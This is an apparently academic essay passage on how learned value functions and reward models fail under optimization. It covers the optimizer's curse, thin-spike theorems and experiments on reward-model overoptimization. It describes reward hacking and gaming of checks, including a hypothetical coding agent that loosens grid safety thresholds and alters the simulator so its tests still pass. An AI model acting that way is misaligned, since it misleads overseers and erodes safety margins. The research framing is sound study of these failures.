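Even then, a rare event may have little influence on what the system learns. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, consider a self-driving system that learns to imitate people. Hazards make up so little of the data that a model that is slightly more accurate at predicting drivers' exact position on a wide road can get a better average score than one that handles hazards far more safely.

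A value hypothesis fits exact data if it gives the right answer in every training case. If a feature never varies across those cases, a hypothesis can give it any weight and still fit. Suppose the feature for passenger survival equals 1 on every recorded drive. Giving it a weight of 1,000 adds 1,000 to the score of every recorded drive and leaves their order unchanged, so data about which of these drives people prefer can't distinguish that weight from 0. Exact scores can't distinguish them either if the hypothesis also contains a constant, because lowering the constant by 1,000 cancels the change.

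Most features that never vary in the data don't matter to anyone, which makes the important ones hard to find. Soares imagines a learner that asks its programmers about wind patterns in the first week and elevation in the second. The programmers lose interest long before it asks whether happy-looking people need to have brains.

### Two features that are always equal

Two features that vary only together cause the same difficulty. Suppose each training case consists of a number of smiles, *x*₁, and a number of happy people, *x*₂. The two numbers are always equal, because everyone who was happy smiled and nobody else did. Three value hypotheses fit these data:

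- Hypothesis A counts smiles, so the score is *x*₁.
- Hypothesis B counts happy people, so the score is *x*₂.
- Hypothesis C takes the average, (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2.

A case with four smiles and four happy people scores 4 under all three hypotheses, and they agree on every other training case too.

Later the system becomes able to produce smiles and happiness separately. A smile takes 1 unit of resources, a happy person takes 2, and the system has 10 units. A plan for *x*₁ smiles and *x*₂ happy people is therefore feasible if *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ ≤ 10 and neither number is negative.

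| Plan | Smiles | Happy people | Score by A | Score by B | Score by C | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best by A and by C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Best by B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Best with equal numbers | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 0 |

A system that maximizes hypothesis A produces ten smiles and no happiness. Hypothesis B gives this plan the lowest score of any feasible plan, although A and B agreed on all the training data.

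Averaging the hypotheses doesn't help. If the system considers A and B equally likely and maximizes the expected score, it maximizes C and chooses the same ten smiles. It makes that choice whenever it gives A a probability above one third. Below one third, it chooses five happy people who don't smile, and at exactly one third, every plan that uses the whole budget ties. An average of linear hypotheses that fit the data is also a linear hypothesis that fits the data, so it also has its maximum at a corner.

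A system that cares only about the average score is right to choose the ten smiles, because their expected score is 5, compared with 3⅓ for the plan with equal numbers. People might still refuse an even chance of making nobody happy, and a system that ranked plans by their lowest score under any hypothesis would choose equal numbers.

Diminishing returns make averaging safer. If A is the square root of *x*₁ and B is the square root of *x*₂, they still agree on all the training data, but their average is highest at about 6.7 smiles and 1.7 happy people. That plan scores 2.58 under A and 1.29 under B, a difference of 1.29, which is much less than the 3.16 for ten smiles and no happy people.

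*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward in much the same way as hypothesis C. The reward is α times what people would really accept plus 1 − α times a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the preference data. If happiness is the real aim and smiles are the spurious feature, the system chooses happiness only when α is above two thirds. A reward with α = 0.6 still leads to a plan with no happy people, because smiles are easier to produce. An appendix gives another example, in which the reward predicts well in training but optimizing it lowers the true rate of acceptance.

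### Directions that the data do not span

The same reasoning works for any number of features if the hypotheses are linear. Each plan is then a list of features *x*, each hypothesis is a list of weights *w*, and the plan's score is *w*·*x*, the sum of each feature times its weight. Two hypotheses *w* and *w*′ agree on a training case *x* when (*w* − *w*′)·*x* = 0, so they agree on all the data when *w* − *w*′ is at right angles to every training case.

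Any plan is the sum of two parts. One lies in the span of the data, meaning it is a sum of scaled training cases, and the other is at right angles to every training case. Hypotheses that fit the data give the same value to the part in the span, so they can disagree only about the other part, and their disagreement doubles when that part doubles.

In the example, the plan (10, 0) is the sum of (5, 5), which lies in the span of the training data, and (5, −5), which doesn't. All three hypotheses score (5, 5) at 5, but they score (5, −5) at 5, −5 and 0, so their totals are the 10, 0 and 5 shown in the table. With a budget of 100, the system would produce 100 smiles, and the highest and lowest scores would differ by 100. A million more training cases with equal numbers wouldn't reduce this disagreement, because they all lie on the same line.

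The data alone don't limit how much the hypotheses can disagree. The hypothesis 100*x*₁ − 99*x*₂ also fits every training case, and it scores ten smiles without happiness at 1,000. Ruling it out requires assuming a limit on the size of the weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which studies robots whose human teachers leave some features underspecified, assumes that the squares of the weights add up to at most 1. In the example, this leaves only A, B and the mixtures between them, so the hypotheses can disagree about the ten smiles by at most 10. According to the same paper, robots can already detect underspecified features from statistical patterns in the teaching data, so at least some of these gaps can be found in advance.

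Real features are rarely exactly equal, and small differences provide some information. Suppose smiles and happy people typically differ by 0.1 in the data, people's ratings have random errors of about 1, and the two weights are known to add up to 1. After 100 ratings, the remaining uncertainty about how to divide the weight changes the score of a typical training case by about 0.1, but changes the score of ten smiles without happiness by about 10. After 10,000 ratings, the uncertainty in the score of the ten smiles falls to about 1. A single rating of the ten smiles would also reduce it to about 1, because the two features differ so much in that case.

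Learning from behaviour leaves a further ambiguity, even with unlimited observations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an expert's choices reveal a reward function only up to a "potential", a function of the state alone. For example, one driver might be paid for moving slowly at a junction, and another for pressing the brake beforehand, by the amount that slowing down would be expected to earn. With working brakes, both drive the same way, so the ambiguity does no harm. But this result assumes that each action's effects stay the same. If someone rewires the pedal, the second driver will keep pressing it. Similarly, when a system gains new abilities, its actions could stop having the effects they had in training.

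### Slack and overestimation

Slack is one of two ways an optimizer can reach a plan that its hypotheses disagree about. For example, the system that maximizes A cuts happiness to get more smiles. A's score for that plan is correct, because the plan does contain ten smiles.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a more realistic case, in which a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. It counts the outages correctly, but it has reduced the safety margin, which wasn't part of its objective. "Few outages" and "few outages with the usual margins" had been equivalent as long as nobody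 changed the thresholds.

The other route is overestimation. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. In the paper's example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, all of it error. With 1,000 such options, it would be about 3.2.

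A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the problem is an overly optimistic estimate of the result, not a bad decision. When all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

Estimates of novel plans are usually less reliable than estimates of ordinary ones, which leads a system to choose worse plans. Suppose a system compares ten ordinary plans, each worth 0, with ten novel plans, each worth −5. Its errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the ordinary plans and 10 for the novel ones. On average, the highest estimate is about 1.5 among the ordinary plans and about 10.4 among the novel ones. The system chooses a novel plan about 95% of the time and loses 5 each time.

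Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and pulls unreliable estimates further. If the prior distribution of true values has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the correction halves estimates for ordinary plans and divides those for novel plans by 101. An estimate of 15 for a novel plan then becomes about 0.15, while an estimate of 1.5 for an ordinary plan becomes 0.75, so the ordinary plan ranks higher. The correction works only with a roughly accurate estimate of how large the system's errors are, including for plans unlike any it has encountered.

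Overestimation produces disagreement when the hypotheses make different errors. A search guided by one hypothesis selects plans that it overrates, and hypotheses without the same error will score those plans lower. If all the hypotheses share the error, they agree on a bad plan. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues note in their agenda that the guarantees for learners that act only when all their plausible hypotheses agree require one of those hypotheses to be correct.

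More data can reduce overestimation if the new cases resemble the plans the search will find, but more data of the old kind may not. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that there is a simple linear problem with four actions in which maximizing the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the system has seen. In the same problem, the loss from a method that is pessimistic about uncertain rewards shrinks toward zero as comparisons accumulate.

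### A value function that is wrong in only one place

Slack involves a variable that the objective leaves out everywhere. With overestimation, even a tiny error can be enough, because the search may go straight to it. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a railway junction. An agent sets two switches, each of which sends a train straight or makes it turn.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
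|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent values three of the four settings exactly as people do, but it causes a crash every time. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and a mistake about just one of them could have the same effect.

Cross and colleagues prove two results about worlds with a finite number of states, where values run from 0 to 1. If people value no state at 1, and they don't value all states equally, then any training process that permits an error on even one state allows a value function whose maximum is the worst state for people. If people do value some states at 1, and their values have at least three levels, a value function with its maximum at the worst state has to be wrong about all the perfect states and at least one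 more. People are therefore much safer in this model when they consider many states perfect. If they considered half of all states perfect, the agent would have to be wrong about more than half of all states.

The thin-spike theorem extends the negative result to a continuous world with *n* variables, each between 0 and 1. Value functions are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. The training process tests the agent on states drawn from some probability density, and guarantees that the agent's value function differs from people's by more than α with probability below β. According to the theorem, for every human value function and every positive α and β, however small, some value function passes this test and is catastrophic. When any optimizer maximizes that function, the expected value to people falls to zero as optimization pressure grows.

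The proof constructs such a function by starting with what people value and adding a spike that rises to 1 at the worst state. It also lowers the true peaks slightly, by less than α, so that they don't tie with the spike. The spike can be thin enough that random tests hit it with probability below β, but a strong optimizer still reaches its top.

With many variables, a spike can be wide in every variable and still fill very little of the space. One that covers half the range of each of 100 variables takes up less than one part in 10³⁰ of the space, so tests that draw states evenly from it will practically never hit the spike. This makes the construction a little less artificial than a one-variable picture suggests.

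Like the result on tradeoff proxies, the theorem shows only that such functions exist. Cross and colleagues call their spiked function not particularly natural, and expect the most natural value functions to be well aligned if the test is strict. This is a serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast, because it would be strange to expect a learned value function to match human values everywhere except at the worst possible state.

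Even if every bad value function is very improbable, bad functions may not be so improbable as a group. Suppose training favours simple functions, and each extra bit of description halves a function's probability. Suppose also that a bad function is a plain one with a spike added, meaning a small region where its value is wrongly very high. Locating a spike among 10 variables, to within a tenth of each range, takes about 33 bits, so a function with a spike in one particular place is about ten billion times less likely. But there are also ten billion places for a spike, and a strong optimizer will find it in any of them. These two factors cancel, which leaves only the bits needed to specify that there is a spike at all. If that takes another 10 bits, functions with a spike somewhere are together about a thousandth as likely as the plain function. With one of these functions, the optimizer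 would end up at an arbitrary state, which needn't be the worst one. This is a rough count, and real training may not work this way.

Better tests can rule out some of these hypotheses. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose describing what people want as a large collection of requirements, each with its own data and passing mark, and holding some of them back from training. A held-out requirement to find tanks on sunny days would expose the tank classifier, though held-out photographs would not. They prove that about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 examples are enough to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how much worse a system does on the whole population of requirements than on its training requirements. The measure is an average of squared violations on a scale from 0 to 1, so a failure on one requirement in a million barely changes it. They leave open how to choose requirements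 that faithfully capture people's intentions.

### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* avoids the objection about likelihood by working with averages. In its model, both the world and people's values are random. The agent knows its world completely, but its only information about people's values is the proxy that it maximizes. If its average result reaches a safety threshold *V*, then the proxy must contain at least

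*D*(*V*, *v*)/*p*

bits of information about what people value. Here *p* is a measure of how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the probability that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over possible worlds, and *p* is the highest of these. The number *v* is slightly above the average result of maximizing a reward function that has nothing to do with people's values. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

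*D*(*V*, *v*) = *V* log₂(*V*/*v*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *v*)),

which grows as *v* falls toward zero.

*D* roughly reflects the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Any particular outcome is probably out of reach, so the proxy has to identify many safe alternatives. The factor 1/*p* is approximately the number of alternatives needed.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, a *v* of 0.001 and a *p* of one in a billion, *D* is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is easy to supply. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer than one in a billion. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that they are. For its coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the contingency plan might need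 millions or billions of these records.

The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. If they were, learning that one outcome is good would give no information about any other, even one that differs by a single character in a log file. Human values are not independent in this way. If they were linear in 100 known features, for example, 100 suitably varied outcomes with exactly known values would be enough to determine the value of every possible outcome, however many there were.

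A second theorem in the paper allows some generalization by sorting outcomes into known groups, with equal values inside each group and independent values across groups. The bound has the same form, but *p* is now the probability that the agent can reach a group. The paper argues that grouping hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. But if a group contains a million outcomes and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and 1/*p* falls from a million to about 1.6. Real cases are presumably somewhere in between.

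The model also assumes that what people value is independent of what is attainable, and that designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its world. Designers need to supply less information at the start if they can correct the objective later. The bound is therefore best read as describing precisely what happens if values don't generalize from familiar outcomes to new ones. Disputes about premise 4 are mainly about how well values do generalize.

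### What changes when a system learns from human text

Language models give a reason to think that values might generalize well, because they are trained on much more than labelled examples. Their training data includes a large share of what people have written, such as accident reports, traffic laws, obituaries and novels about false smiles. Passenger survival varies a great deal in those texts, even if it never varies in the recorded drives. In the smile example, one sentence explaining that people value a smile as a sign of happiness would be evidence against both A and C. Current models can usually tell which of several meanings a person intends, and they can respond with a clarifying question when they can't.

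So a system that learns from text may have few hypotheses left, and those may agree about plans that are very unlike its labelled data. This is the strongest objection to premise 4, and it also bears on premise 3. It partly answers Soares's worry that programmers will leave out of the training set whatever is too obvious for them to notice, because much of that still turns up in writing. The objection is most convincing for plans with faults that people have already described, such as a galaxy full of tiny smiling faces. It is weaker for a plan that makes hundreds of small changes whose combined effect nobody has considered. People's judgements about such a plan may be unsettled, and a model that reproduces those judgements faithfully would reproduce the disagreement too.

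The usual reply is that knowing what people want is different from pursuing it. Soares compares a machine that understands its designers' intentions to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex only for reproduction but don't conclude that contraception is wrong. Similarly, an AI could know exactly what its designers meant and still pursue the objective that training gave it.

A commenter on Arbital's page about ambiguous inductions reached a similar view from the opposite starting point. The commenter argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two ways of classifying a strange new image, so the difficulty seemed to be motivation rather than learning ability. Someone replied that a system that uses induction to learn what a "user" is, or what a user wants, can't assume it has already solved that problem. The commenter agreed, but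 added that easier inferences can guide harder ones if the designers know how far to trust the easiest.

Even if a model understands what people want, training still has to select which of the many things it understands becomes its objective. "Do what people want" and "do what the people rating you approve of" agree as long as the raters notice everything that matters, but they disagree about plans that fool the raters. A model that understands people well understands both objectives, so its understanding doesn't determine which one it ends up with.

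But the reply also gives up part of the original argument. The airport driver could know that its passengers want to survive and still speed because its only objective is to arrive quickly. Premises 1 and 2 can explain that outcome, but comparing the driver's hypotheses about human values would reveal no disagreement, because it isn't uncertain about what people want. Premise 4 can help detect danger only in a system that acts on what it has learned about human values, and in such a system better knowledge of those values is a real remedy. *Magical Categories* argued that the main difficulty is communicating the boundaries of concepts like "good", which no training data can fully mark out. The success of language models with human concepts is evidence against that claim, but much weaker evidence about which objective a system will end up pursuing.

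## What experiments with learned reward models show

Developers often train language models against an objective that a second network has learned from people's choices, which makes it possible to test the argument by experiment. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The second network, called a reward model, gives each response a score, and training adjusts it until the preferred responses tend to score higher. The usual method assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability

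1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%.

The policy is the model that writes the responses. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Researchers usually measure optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old distributions of responses, which is zero if the two distributions are identical.

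Reward models trained on the same choices are competing hypotheses about what people value, like the ones that counted smiles and happy people. If the argument is right, their scores will be similar for ordinary responses but diverge as a policy is optimized to score highly on one of them. If another scorer is used to represent what people really want, the policy's score from that scorer may eventually fall.

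### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of them to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Optimizing against a proxy first raised the gold score and then lowered it, a pattern they call overoptimization. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed the formula

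*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If β halves and α stays the same, the policy can go twice as far before the decline begins, and the peak is twice as high. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The researchers chose the formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it held when they went on to 60,000.

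Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in training, but stop being better beyond some length. Random error doesn't easily explain the decline. If a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the gold score keeps rising with the proxy's score, only more slowly, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

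The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference data, and used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

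Training a proxy on more data raises the gold score that optimizing it can reach, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each one made possible. That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, matching the gain from increasing 600 comparisons to 9,700 would take about 260,000 comparisons in total, and a third gain of the same size would take about 11 million. A plain logarithm fits nearly as well and predicts slightly faster growth, while growth in proportion to the data fits badly.

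A better judge seems to help more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. A language model called the verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and those decisions determined the reward. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the verifier's decisions.

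With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reward rose sharply while the three judges' scores improved much less. Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria the verifier had newly marked as met. The share that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward. So the gap between a proxy and a better judge doesn't have to widen, at least over a training run of this length.

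### Reward models that match until one of them is optimized

The most direct test of premise 4 is *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). For each of three tasks and three model sizes, the researchers trained 25 reward models on the same data. These came from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed, with five separate fine-tuning runs from each. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so they were interchangeable by the usual test.

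The researchers then let one reward model choose the best of *n* summaries and asked the others to score its choice.

| *n* | Score from the model that chose | From models with the same pretraining | From models with other pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The gap between the first and last scores grows from 0.15 at *n* = 2 to 0.53 at *n* = 64, as the argument predicts. But about 76% of the gain also appears in the scores from models with other pretraining, at every *n*. Independent random errors would produce a constant share like this, so the results look more like the optimizer's curse than a search that has reached unusual summaries. That isn't surprising, because even the best of 64 summaries is one the unoptimized policy could easily have written.

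As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the penalty for leaving the starting model was weak. When training used the smallest reward models, a larger evaluator's score for the policy rose from −0.97 to −0.40 as the researchers reduced this penalty from 0.5 to 0.1, then fell to −1.78 at 0.01. With the largest reward models, the score kept rising as the penalty fell, from −0.74 to 1.73.

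The other half of the prediction, that reward models agree on ordinary outputs, is only roughly true. Two of the largest reward models with different pretraining disagreed 22% of the time about which of two unoptimized summaries was better. They were equally accurate but made different mistakes. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) likewise found that identically trained reward models disagreed about responses in a standard benchmark. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that a response is novel, so it is more useful to look at how much disagreement increases.

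Pretraining also influences which answers a reward model scores highly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared two reward models trained on the same 80,000 comparisons, one built on the Llama family of language models and the other on Gemma. Both models scored one-word answers to the question "What is the greatest thing ever?" They differed in how they ranked words about agency, such as personal success, and words about communion, meaning ties to other people. Training on more comparisons reduced the difference, but even very large amounts of data didn't always remove it. Where the comparisons provide little evidence, the scores seem to depend on what the network learned in pretraining.

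One result fits the argument less well. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained policies under weaker and stronger penalties for moving away from the starting model. With a stronger penalty, the policy's responses were closer to the centre of the reward models' training data, yet the reward models were more uncertain about them. The paper suggests that the low variety of the responses contributed to this. Distance from the centre is a crude measure of novelty because it ignores direction. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that reward models agree about responses near their training data.

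### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several of them should make each mistake harder to exploit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ensembles of five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seed. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers made a quarter of them wrong to imitate disagreement among people.

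In best-of-*n* sampling, scoring responses cautiously when the five proxies disagreed eliminated the decline, even with *n* = 12,500. When some labels were wrong, the final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single proxy. In reinforcement learning, cautious scoring reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the starting model. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

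Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, particularly if their members came from different pretraining runs, but the policy still learned some tricks that every member rewarded. Only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid getting them wrong.

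The two studies may differ partly because they count different things as errors. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model defines quality. If it scores lists too highly and the proxies learn to do the same, a policy that writes lists is not counted as making an error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preference data and examined the outputs directly. They also used two evaluators, and the one not trained on the preference data showed more overoptimization than the one that was.

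*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the judges' scores alone aren't enough to detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges all give a response 8 points. The response may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every judge may overrate it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

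Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding judges. If *J* judges have errors of equal size and an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

*J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than two. The estimate may be too low, however, because it measures errors against another model's scores, and noise in those scores looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. In a separate test on mathematics problems, using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct answers selected by 2.8 percentage points, to 10%.

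Results from Mahmoud and colleagues' two verifiers suggest that very different models make some of the same errors. The weak verifier wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both made each kind of mistake in nearly the same proportions. For instance, both accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the three frontier judges could share such errors too.

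These results weaken the conclusion of the four premises in one respect. Value hypotheses often disagree about the plans an optimizer ranks highest, but all the available hypotheses agree about some of the bad ones, such as the lists and the long summaries.

### What happens to features that the reward leaves out

A learned reward model reads the whole response, so no feature is strictly missing from it in the way that rest is missing from the factory's output. Rubrics are closer to the case Russell describes because their criteria are written down. In the medical and science rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for getting things right or leaving things out.

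That imbalance had a large effect. After training on medical questions with the strong verifier, the three frontier judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Conciseness is like rest in the factory example, because each added fact or disclaimer reduces it. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and call their explanation correlational, but this result is about as close as the experiments come to premise 1.

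Researchers have measured length more often than any other feature. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the average response grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments). In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), responses approached the maximum length the model could produce, which is the edge of the feasible set. An ensemble of reward models that penalized disagreement among them didn't prevent this, but an ensemble that used its lowest score gave shorter responses.

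But the growth in length isn't always a means to a higher reward. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that most of the growth in its GRPO experiment came from incorrect answers, while correct ones stayed about the same length. It attributes this to how GRPO spreads credit over the tokens of a response. Quality doesn't require the extra length either. When *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescaled the reward to take length into account, responses grew by only 7 tokens and the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

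Restraining one feature can push the optimizer toward another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters against a reward model, with and without a penalty on length. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate:

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
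|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The researchers suggest that short answers leave less room for hedging, and that reward models treat the lack of hedging as confidence. The cauldron-filling machine got around its weight limit in a similar way.

The same experiment contains some of the clearest cases of features that barely changed. Without the length penalty, stated confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their levels before training. With the penalty, multiple-choice accuracy didn't change and, as far as the researchers could tell, neither did the model's tendency to give in when a user disagrees.

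*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers an explanation of why optimization makes some features more or less common and leaves others unchanged. Suppose a share *p* of the starting model's responses has some feature, such as flattery. Under weak optimization, the change in that share is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average reward between responses with the feature and responses without it. If there is no difference, the share stays the same. For the same difference, the share changes about 25 times as much for a feature found in half of all responses as for one found in 1%. Strong optimization depends more on the highest rewards, so a feature that lowers the average reward can still spread if it is common among the highest-scoring responses.

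*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. It preserved earlier abilities much better than training on example answers did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes this to the policy learning from its own recent responses, rather than to an explicit penalty for leaving the starting model. These results are evidence against expecting today's training to push hundreds of features to extremes. They are weaker evidence about premise 1 in general, because both studies mainly measured whether old skills survived, and a policy can keep its skills while its answers become longer or more flattering.

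### An experiment that would count the features

None of these experiments measures how many omitted features move, or how far. Most track only a few features that researchers already suspected. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on removing a bias from preference learning, and none reported enough about other features to show whether the bias had been removed or just replaced by another. The policies also produce only text, where features compete mainly for space and the reader's attention. Gao and colleagues note that their policies weren't capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and that their formulas may fail for policies that are.

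A better test would start with a list of, say, 200 measurable features of a response, such as sentence length, reading level, and the number of questions, names, apologies and warnings. The reward would be a simple formula that uses only five of them, so researchers would know that it omits the other 195. They would train policies at several levels of optimization pressure, with and without a penalty for diverging from the starting model, and repeat each run with different random seeds.

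The researchers would also need control runs with a random reward, because training changes some features whatever the reward is. At a 5% significance threshold, about 10 of the 195 features would appear to move by chance alone. For each feature, they would report how many standard deviations it moved compared with the control runs. They would also have to measure how unusual the combination of changes is, given how the features normally vary together.

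To test premise 4, reward models built on different base models would then score the outputs, and people would judge a sample of the outputs to catch errors that all the reward models share. If the argument is right, more features should change as optimization pressure increases, and the reward models should disagree most about outputs in which many features have changed. If only a few features change a lot and the rest stay within the range of the control runs, premise 2 is wrong about this kind of training, and monitoring a short list of features might be enough.

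## What a system can do when its value hypotheses disagree about its best plans

A system that can compare its value hypotheses could raise an alarm whenever they disagree about a plan, and leave the decision to people. But if the argument is right, the hypotheses disagree about nearly all the best plans, so the alarm would sound for almost every plan worth considering. In the example with smiles and happy people, where a smile costs 1 unit, a happy person costs 2 and the budget is 10, hypotheses A and B agree about only one of the plans that use the whole budget. The alarm would sound for all the others, so it wouldn't help people choose between them.

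Soares's learner has the same problem. It asks about real gaps in the data, but it asks too many questions, and it asks about wind and elevation long before it asks about brains.

### Which disagreements need a question

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the system does. Suppose a plan scores 10 points under one hypothesis and 100 under another, and no other plan scores more than 5 under either. The plan is best under both hypotheses despite the 90-point difference, so the system can go ahead. But if the plan scores 8 under one and 10 under the other, and a second plan scores 9 under both, the best plan depends on which hypothesis is right, even though they differ by only 2 points. By this test, the system doesn't need to ask about wind patterns as long as every plan it is considering leaves the wind unchanged.

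The system can also work out how much an answer would raise its expected score. If A and B are equally likely, its best plan without asking is to make ten smiles, with an expected score of 5. If it asks first, it will make ten smiles when the answer is A and five happy people when the answer is B, for an expected score of 7.5. The answer raises the expected score by 2.5 points, so the system should ask if asking would lower the score by less than that.

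This calculation depends on the system's own probabilities. If A has a probability *p* above one third, the answer is worth 5(1 − *p*) points. If asking lowers the score by 0.1 points, a system that is more than 98% sure of A will not ask, and if it is wrong, nobody ends up happy. A hypothesis the system has never considered adds nothing to the value of asking, so if none of its hypotheses involves brains, it has no reason to ask about them.

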